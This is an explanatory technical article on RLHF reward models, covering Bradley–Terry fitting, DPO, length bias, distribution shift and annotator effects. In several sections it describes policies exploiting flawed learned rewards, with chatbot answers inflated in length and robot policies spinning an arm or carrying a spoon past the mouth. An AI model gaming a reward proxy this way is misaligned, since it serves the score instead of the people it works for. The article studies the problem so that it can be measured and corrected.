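# Reward models and annotation features that shift between training and deployment

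## What a reward model is and what can change after training

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers of AI assistants use these scores because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers is better, and doing so is much easier than writing the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and then train a language model, called the policy, to give responses that score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in November 2026, notes that AI-generated preference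 labels do about as well as human ones in academic comparisons, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

A reward model's score can depend on anything in the training data that correlated with people's choices. If people mostly chose the longer answers, extra length alone may raise the score. This does little harm while longer answers are still better, but many things can change that between training and deployment.

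### Collecting preference pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a useful example because Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the whole process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. OpenAI then split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and most of the responses came from OpenAI's models at an earlier stage of training.

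Other projects show people only two responses and ask them to mark their preference on a scale. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, then reduced it to a binary label before training, as Lambert describes. The label doesn't record how strong the preference was. It is also relative, so both responses may be wrong and the preferred one may only be less wrong than the other.

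People disagree about these comparisons too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model's accuracy of 70-odd per cent may not be as poor as it looks.

### Fitting the reward

To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it gives

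$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One way to arrive at this formula, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, is to suppose that every response has a hidden value and that the annotator perceives each value with some random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the sigmoid comes out exactly.

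Take a pair with rewards of 1.2 and 0.7. The difference is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that people will choose the first response 62% of the time. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss on this pair is about 0.47 if the annotator chose the first response and about 0.97 if they chose the second. Widening the gap in favour of the chosen response from 0.5 to 2 would reduce the loss to 0.13.

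This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. The loss also has no term for why one response scores higher than the other. If the chosen response is better argued and also 200 words longer, giving weight to either argument or length widens the gap in reward. How training divides the weight between them depends on the statistics of the whole set of pairs.

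### Training or selecting a policy with the reward

The simplest way to improve a policy with a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but it can select strongly for whatever raises the score. If sixteen responses are equally good and the reward depends even slightly on length, best-of-16 will tend to return a long one.

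Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The developers generate responses, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the notation of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

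where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues included such a penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It limits every kind of movement, whether the responses are getting better or merely longer.

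Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximises the objective above, the reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response whose log-probability has risen by 12 and a rejected one whose log-probability has risen by 7 have implicit rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, and the predicted preference is again 0.62. Because the pairs and the loss are the same as before, a feature that correlates with the label can enter the implicit reward just as it enters an explicit one. The problem is harder to inspect in DPO because the reward is part of the policy.

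### Annotation features, spurious and otherwise

An annotation feature is any property of the response, the annotator or the collection procedure that correlates with the preference label in the training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) labelled every response in two human preference datasets with 84 features, including length, politeness, emotional tone and agreement with the user, and added what the datasets recorded about the annotators. One dataset was PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to a later training method of the same name. It contains responses from 21 language models, and which of them had written a response was the strongest determinant of how the reward models behaved. The reward models were not given the name of the language model and responded to its style instead.

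A spurious feature predicts the label in training but does not determine how good the response is. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) say that changing such a feature while holding fixed everything that bears on quality should leave human preferences unchanged. They also say that a spurious feature may influence annotators, who do sometimes pick the longer or more formal of two answers with the same content. These statements are hard to reconcile if "preferences" means the recorded choices, since those would change with length. It seems more sensible to read "preferences" as quality as the developer intends it. On that reading, calling a feature spurious is partly a decision about what the reward model is for, which preference data cannot settle.

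Length is harder to classify than the name of the model that wrote the answer, because it is only sometimes a sign of quality. If someone asks how to renew a passport, a short answer might list the documents and the fee. A longer answer could improve on it by adding the processing time and what to do if the old passport is lost, but another could reach the same length by repeating the question, adding two disclaimers and summarising itself. Length is therefore partially informative, and treating it as noise can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of making rewards less dependent on length. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other split the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled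 the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### What can change after training

A reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its training data, under the instructions they were given. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when producing training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To test how well the reward model predicted other people's choices, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for those outside them. The drop is small, but this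 was an easy test because all five groups came from one team working on one project. It gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of doctors, teenagers or people who write in another language.

**The prompts and the source models.** A reward model trained on casual chat may later score answers to legal questions, and one trained on answers from many models may later score answers from just one. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as different collections of pairs about helpfulness. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, and compared these with a ceiling, a strong model trained on the original labels. With ordinary training, the average gap to the ceiling was 1.0 percentage point on the training dataset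 and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, so most of the gap would have remained even with the original labels. Because the datasets differ in their prompts, response sources, response styles and labelling rules, the experiment cannot show which difference caused the gap.

The move from many source models to one is almost built into the pipeline. Preference datasets often compare responses from different models. In best-of-N or reinforcement learning, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a cue such as "this reads like the better model" does little to distinguish them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models were less likely to rank a pair correctly when the same model had written both responses.

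**The responses change once a policy is optimised against the reward.** The developer causes this change, and it moves responses towards whatever the reward model mistakenly scores highly. If length raises the score, training makes responses longer, until the reward model is scoring answers longer than nearly anything its annotators compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length in the preference data. A common precaution is to keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent. This keeps the data closer to the responses the reward model will score, though the next round of optimisation changes those responses again.

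A reward model's deployment distribution consists of the prompts, responses and people involved when the model is used, including responses from a policy optimised against it.

### How common a feature is, and what it predicts

All of these changes can make a feature more or less common or change its relation to preference, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose that people chose the longer response in 60% of the training pairs. At deployment, big differences in length might occur twice as often while people still favour the longer response 60% of the time. Length then predicts preference as well as it did in training, and a reward that relies on it is no more misleading than before. Alternatively, the distribution of lengths might stay the same while people now favour the longer response only 40% of the time. A histogram of response lengths would not reveal this change, and the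 reward would still favour longer responses although people usually prefer shorter ones.

A change in the mix of prompts can produce the second case even if nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose half the training prompts are how-to requests, where people choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and half are factual questions, where they choose it 40% of the time. Overall, they choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If nine in ten prompts at deployment are factual questions, that figure falls to 44%. This shift will cause errors in a reward model that has learned only the average, but not in one that has learned to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. Optimisation can also link the two kinds of change, by first making long answers common and then producing answers so long that the extra words no longer help.

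Moya and colleagues measured the effect of a changed relation between attributes and quality by training a language model with DPO on pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated with quality in the training data. The model ranked 92% of new pairs correctly when the correlation stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. The experiment shows the mechanism, but we cannot reliably infer from it how large the drop would be with real preference data, where no one has a list of which attributes count. The accompanying theory implies that reliance on a spurious feature is harmless while the feature's statistics stay the same, and that collecting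 more pairs from the same source does not remove this reliance.

This suggests that someone who has to train or approve a reward model should first measure its reliance on a feature, meaning how much the reward changes when the feature changes and the response's quality does not. The next step is to check whether the feature still predicts preference in the deployment distribution, because a relation that holds may be worth keeping, and a partially informative feature may predict preference for some prompts but not others. They should choose a remedy only after these checks, because the right one depends on what has changed and whether anyone can name the feature responsible. The last step is to optimise a policy or run best-of-N against the corrected reward and examine the resulting responses. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs cannot replace this test, because removing one bias may lead optimisation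 to exploit another that is correlated with it.

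## Why training on preference pairs gives weight to response length

Policies trained with RLHF usually write longer answers than the models they started from. Early papers noted this and mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length accounted for nearly all of the gain in reward on one dataset.

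### Length in early RLHF experiments

The experiments used three public sources of preference pairs. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. The team used 100,000 pairs from Stack, which contains answers from technical question-and-answer sites, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies that a language model wrote under contrasting prompts, one of which might ask for an unhelpful reply. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

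They then sorted the policy's outputs from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared average rewards within each band. A gain within a band must come from something other than length. The rest of the gain comes from outputs moving into bands with higher token counts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
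| Share of the reward gain found within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Share of training pairs with the longer response chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low. Few outputs from before training were as long as those from after it, so there was little to compare within each length band. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so increases in length could contribute less.

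The team also trained policies to reach a target length, without using the learned reward. These policies beat the starting model about as often as the ones trained on the learned reward, which is a poor result for the learned reward because the target used no information except length. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Taking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed the writing in some other way too, perhaps by making it more descriptive.

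In the last two rows of the table, people and upvotes favoured the longer answer only slightly, yet the rewards correlated closely with length. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a reward based purely on quality would also correlate with length if better answers tended to be longer. But when Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs, they found that the gap between the two responses' rewards stayed near zero for most pairs. In most of the pairs that the reward model ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred response was the longer one. In the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes, the preferred response was the shorter one. The model seems to have learned length from a minority of easy pairs and little from the rest.

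These were small models, and the field has changed since 2023. Responses can also grow longer when the reward isn't learned from preference pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2026 work by Mahmoud and colleagues on rewards computed from a checklist of criteria. In that work, criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt satisfied more of them.

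### The weights that training settles on

Moya and colleagues designed their hotel experiment to test a theory of how preference training gives weight to irrelevant features. The theory describes each response by a list of numbers $\phi$, its features, and lets the reward be a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top\phi$. For each preference pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Two averages over the training pairs then determine the result:

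$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The vector $\mu$ gives the average of the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value on each feature. If chosen responses are longer on average, its length entry is positive. The diagonal of the matrix $\Sigma$ shows how large the differences in each feature are, and the off-diagonal entries show which differences occur together. If the higher-quality response is usually also the longer one, the entry for quality and length is positive.

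The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a scale factor $\beta$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

The quantity $\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ is the margin, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. When margins are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. Substituting this gives

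$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

Training settles where the gradient is zero, which is where

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The paper derives this for DPO, where $\theta$ is the change from the starting policy's weights. An ordinary reward model with a linear score is the special case where $\beta = 1$ and the starting weights are zero.

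With one quality feature $q$ and one length feature $\ell$, the equation can be solved by hand. The weight on length is

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell - \dfrac{\Sigma_{q\ell}}{\Sigma_{qq}}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{\ell\ell} - \dfrac{\Sigma_{q\ell}^2}{\Sigma_{qq}}}$$

The denominator is positive unless the two features are perfectly correlated, so the numerator determines the sign. Its first term, $\mu_\ell$, is the mean bias. Chosen responses are longer on average, so length predicts the label. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, appears whenever differences in length and quality are correlated. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, for any number of features, if either the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious features get nonzero weight unless the terms cancel exactly.

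### A worked example

Let $\beta = 2$, so that the factor $2/\beta$ is 1, and suppose the training pairs have

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.16\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

with quality first and length second. Solving $\Sigma\theta = \mu$ gives a weight of 0.08 on quality and 0.04 on length. The mean bias alone would put 0.107 on length, and the correlation with quality takes away 0.067.

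The average margin in training is $2 \times (0.08 \times 0.2 + 0.04 \times 0.16) = 0.0448$, of which quality contributes 0.032 and length 0.0128. Suppose that at deployment the better responses are shorter by the same average amount, so that the mean length difference is −0.16, and the other averages stay the same. Length then subtracts 0.0128, and the margin falls to 0.0192. If the length difference averaged zero instead, the margin would be the 0.032 from quality, though length would still raise or lower the margins of individual pairs at random. A reward model without access to length would have put a weight of 0.1 on quality, for an average margin of 0.04 both before and after the reversal. Compared with that model, using length raises the average margin by 0.0048 in training and lowers it by 0.0208 after the reversal.

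Length can get a nonzero weight even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. With $\mu = (0.2,\ 0)$ and the same $\Sigma$, the formula gives a weight of 0.133 on quality and −0.067 on length, so the reward penalises length. In these pairs the better response tends to be the longer one, so if people chose on quality alone, chosen responses would be somewhat longer on average. Since the average lengths are equal, the shorter response must have won more often at any given level of quality than it would have on quality alone, and the fitted reward reflects that.

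The term "leakage" can mislead here because it fits only the start of training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe spurious features as inheriting the predictive signal of the features they correlate with. This is a fair account of the start, when all the weights are zero and the first update is proportional to $\mu$, so length gains weight simply because chosen responses are longer. By the time the weights settle, a positive correlation with quality has lowered the weight on length.

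Some evidence from real data fits the prediction of a negative weight. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for each size of length gap, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length then fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. I would not rely on the WebGPT figure, because accuracy there fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, which a two-feature model cannot explain. Balancing length doesn't balance all the features that go with it, such as the amount of detail, and a reward for those features would still favour longer outputs.

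More recent reward models can wrongly favor either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer at about chance level when it was concise and much more often when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. Pushing the mean length difference too low would have this effect under the formula, but Fein and colleagues did not measure that difference in the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

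### When length gets no weight

The exception in Theorem 4.1 matters more than the word "generically" implies. With $\mu = (0.2,\ 0.1)$ and the same $\Sigma$, the weights are 0.1 on quality and exactly 0 on length, even though chosen responses are longer on average and length correlates with quality.

This case also arises when everything works as intended. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, only quality affects their choices, and the reward model's features fully capture quality. Let $w$ be the true weights, with a zero for length. When margins are small, the average lead of the chosen response is $\mu = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Sigma w$. Substituting this into the equilibrium equation gives $\theta = w$, so length gets no weight. A true quality weight of 0.1 produces exactly the $\mu$ of $(0.2,\ 0.1)$.

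So a fully trained reward does not depend on length just because better answers are longer. In the first example, the mean length difference was 0.16, which is 0.06 more than quality accounts for, and the length weight comes entirely from that excess. Annotators would produce the excess if they favoured long answers for their own sake, or if they noticed some part of quality that the reward model does not detect. For example, if longer answers contain more correct facts and the reward model is bad at checking facts, length serves as a rough substitute for factual accuracy. The two causes have the same effect on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but they call for different responses, because in the second case length carries real information that the reward model cannot get any other way.

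Stopping training early can also leave weight on length. With $\mu = (0.2,\ 0.1)$, gradient descent in small steps first raises the weight on length to about 0.019, when the weight on quality is about 0.06, and then brings the weight on length back towards zero.

### What the theory assumes

The reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features (the paper calls the corresponding policy log-linear). Neural reward models can form new features during training, which this requirement excludes. They can also reward length for how-to requests and ignore it for factual questions, which the requirement allows only if the fixed features already include that combination of length and request type.

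The formula also requires small margins because it approximates the sigmoid with a straight line. The approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, where the predicted preference is 73%, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. Many reward models produce larger margins than that on easy pairs. In two of three simulations with linear models, Moya and colleagues found that margins grew past 1 during training, and the formula then underestimated the weight on spurious features. They propose multiplying all the weights by one factor, which raises the predicted weight on length but doesn't change its ratio to the weight on quality.

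The third assumption is that changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed leaves preferences unchanged. It implies that the correct weight on the feature is zero, so any other weight is an error. This assumption often fails for length, which is partially informative and can also sway annotators directly. The equilibrium equation does not depend on the assumption, so it still gives the weight that length will receive, but it does not show whether that weight is too high.

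### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

The equation $\Sigma\theta = (2/\beta)\mu$ does not include the number of pairs. A larger sample from the same source gives better estimates of the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so the weights move closer to the values those averages imply. In the worked example, the standard error of the length weight falls from about 0.08 with 100 pairs, which is twice the weight, to about 0.008 with 10,000, making it more certain that the reward will favour length.

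Theorem 5.3 turns this into a statement about deployment. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a reward with weights $\theta$ assigns to the preferred response in deployment pairs, let $\theta_Q$ be the best possible weights for those pairs, and let $\theta_P$ be the weights that unlimited training data would produce. For a reward $\hat\theta$ trained on $n$ pairs, the theorem gives

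$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon_n}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The estimation term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift term does not contain $n$. As $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta_P$, the shortfall on the left converges to the shift term, so the error persists, which the upper bound alone wouldn't prove. The result needs some further conditions, mainly that the features are bounded and that the deployment pairs do not vary far more than the training pairs in directions where training gave little information.

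The argument applies only to data with the same averages. Pairs from other annotators, other prompts or a newer policy can change $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which can make the weights better or worse. Whether another 50,000 comparisons are worth paying for therefore depends partly on how they will differ from the existing ones.

Moya and colleagues tested whether the conclusion holds in a neural network, where the features may not stay fixed and the margins may not be small. They gave each invented item a hidden quality, which determined the preference labels. They used this quality to generate ten noisy quality features, ten spurious features and a single shortcut number, then scrambled them all together with a fixed random network so that the reward model could not read them directly. They trained the model on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and tested it on pairs where the spurious correlations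 were reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every training size, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was consistently following the wrong cues. Accuracy rose to about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties, meaning pairs of equally good items with balanced labels.

The test strongly favored the shortcut. The noise in each quality feature was as large as the variation in quality itself, while the shortcut tracked quality with a strength of 6 and noise of only 0.15, so any sensible learner would rely on the shortcut. The 25% result therefore shows that a 64-fold increase in data can fail to help, but it doesn't indicate how badly a typical reward model would do. It also fits the analysis of the exception above, because the network received only noisy measurements of quality.

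### High test accuracy and failed policies

Robotics researchers had run into the same problem before most of the work on language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on preferences between simulated robot movements. The true reward is known in this setting, an advantage that language lacks. The team used it to generate the preference labels, hid it during training, and then used it to evaluate the resulting policies.

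With 52,326 preference pairs, the reward models ranked new pairs of movements correctly 93% to 98% of the time. The policies trained on them did badly all the same:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

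The learned rewards scored these failed policies above the successful ones, so weak reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the training data contained a slight correlation between the speed of the arm's joints and the true reward. The policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. These speeds did not appear in the training data, but the reward model scored them highly.

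The failure in the feeding task is a closer parallel to length. The distance between spoon and mouth does matter in feeding. But nearly all the training movements approached the face from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in one direction, and the policy carried it past the mouth and behind the head. Extra length in an answer may similarly help up to a point that the training pairs seldom go beyond.

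Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant features from the input improved the reaching policy nearly in proportion to the number removed. Noise in the preference labels made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Hiding a relevant feature had the largest effect. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. The reward model had put extra weight on the remaining features, including some irrelevant ones. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so its absence interfered with learning the reward rather than with doing the task.

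These networks were small and had hand-built inputs, and their success rates don't apply to chatbots. In both cases, though, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a particular cue, because a cue that works in the training pairs also works in those held-out pairs.

### When a planted cue does little harm

Language models don't always learn to rely on such cues. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built nine training sets with an artificial pattern in the preferred answers. In one, correct solutions to mathematics problems contained certain common words. In another, correct answers to questions about a document contained a date. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the pairs. They trained three sizes of Llama model with DPO, a related method called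 KTO, and plain supervised fine-tuning, for a total of 162 trained models.

Going from 10% to 90% often, but not always, lowered accuracy. With DPO, average accuracy went from 77.5% to 78.1% on the mathematics problems with planted words, and from 31.1% to 30.2% on the document questions with planted dates. The worst case was a dataset where the preferred answer to every document question was that there was no answer. Accuracy there fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning and from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO. In one mathematics dataset, where all correct answers lay between 1 and 5, accuracy with supervised fine-tuning rose from 53.8% to 64.3%.

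This seems to conflict with the hotel experiment, where reversing the correlation sharply reduced DPO's accuracy, but the two experiments tested the model differently. In the hotel test, the irrelevant attributes pointed to the worse option, so relying on them led to a wrong choice. Shuieh and colleagues had the model write its own answer and checked whether it was correct. A model that has learned to include a date can add one to a correct answer and still be marked correct. The measured accuracy would not reveal that habit, just as a test of factual accuracy would not show that a policy's answers had doubled in length.

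Every training set also contained the pattern, so the comparison cannot reveal harm that was already present at 10%. The experiment did not measure DPO's implicit reward, which might have favoured the planted words even where accuracy did not fall. The results are still evidence against assuming that a strong correlation in the training data must ruin a model. How much harm the correlation does depends on whether the feature ever conflicts with quality in deployment.

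## How annotator context and data collection affect the reward

A reward model can learn about length directly from the text of a response, but it usually receives no information about who the annotators were or how the developers recruited them. Both can still affect the reward, because annotators often write the prompts, can choose only among the responses they are given, and make choices that reflect what they want.

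Two public datasets were collected in different ways. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork site Prolific and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. Each person chose between an open conversation, one about their values and one about something controversial, then wrote the first prompt. Up to four language models answered, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then supplied all later responses in that conversation, so a person's first ratings limited what they could compare afterwards. The type of conversation clearly affected the topics people raised. Their backgrounds had some effect too, although people of many backgrounds wrote about every topic.

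*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which contains choices from 3,603 people in five countries. The team hired annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, compared with £9 for PRISM. Annotators picked the best of four responses, all written by the same Llama model. For the first prompt in each conversation, the team had the model write three deliberately different responses and one ordinary one.

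### What reward models memorise from these datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues used both datasets to study which features reward models memorise. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares how well reward models predict a choice when the pair was in their training data and when it was not:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

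Suppose reward models give a pair's chosen response a 90% chance on average if they trained on the pair, and 40% if they did not. The pair then scores 0.5. A pair with 95% and 93% scores only 0.02, because the reward models get it right even without training on it.

The team trained 25 reward models per dataset on different subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They included or held out all of an annotator's pairs together, so that a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs and the English-language part of Community Alignment about 137,000. The team then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation score from the 84 response features and the datasets' records of annotators, source models and strength of preference. The network explained 39% of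 the variation in the scores on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. To rank the features, the team used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it.

On PRISM, where the identity of the source model mattered most, the reward models' average scores for the 21 source models closely followed the annotators' ratings of them. The reward models did poorly on pairs where someone preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model. They ranked such pairs much worse when the pairs were held out of training, so they had apparently learned these exceptions one by one. Verhoeven and colleagues call source-model identity a dataset artefact, which is a little harsh, since an answer from a better model is more likely to be good.

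In Community Alignment, which has only one source model, the annotators' details mattered more. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people who had not studied beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English proficiency or topics, but roughly nine in ten had joined in a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues had added to bring in less educated people. Education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that their effects cannot be separated with this data.

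The held-out results fit poorly with the paper's description of the recruitment wave as a memorised shortcut. Each reward model still trained on most of the other second-wave people, so a cue shared by the whole wave should have helped with the held-out ones. The reward models more likely had to learn these people's choices individually.

In both datasets, reward models also memorised pairs where people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity, because a good reward model would handle easy pairs with general rules and memorise only difficult ones. However, these pairs were easy for the annotators but not for the reward models, which ranked held-out pairs of this kind hardly more accurately than others. The Community Alignment result is better evidence of the pattern than the PRISM result, because the PRISM training loss included a term for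 the gap between the two ratings and so treated strong preferences differently by design.

Length affected the reward models' scores more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. This was true even on PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues had told the language models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway people. The reward models seem to have relied on length by default and memorised the training pairs where it did not predict the preferred response. They treated refusals similarly, favouring compliance on new pairs and memorising the cases where people preferred a refusal.

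These reward models had 1 billion parameters, and the team trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best validation accuracy. The extra passes suit a study of memorisation, but they probably produced more memorisation than a developer would normally see. A smaller check on PRISM used a 3-billion-parameter model and held each pair out of only two subsets. Its scores correlated strongly with those from the 1-billion-parameter models, and the ranking of features was nearly the same. Neither experiment provides much evidence about reward models above 10 billion parameters.

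Some pairs remained difficult even after training. On PRISM, many of these pairs involved politically charged topics, where people with different views may choose different responses and no single reward can match all their choices.

### Pooling annotators who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It might be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or their mood that day. When developers pool choices made under different hidden contexts, the Bradley–Terry loss determines how the reward combines them.

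Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the whole pool that prefers response $y$ to response $z$. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, the loss is lowest when every response $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

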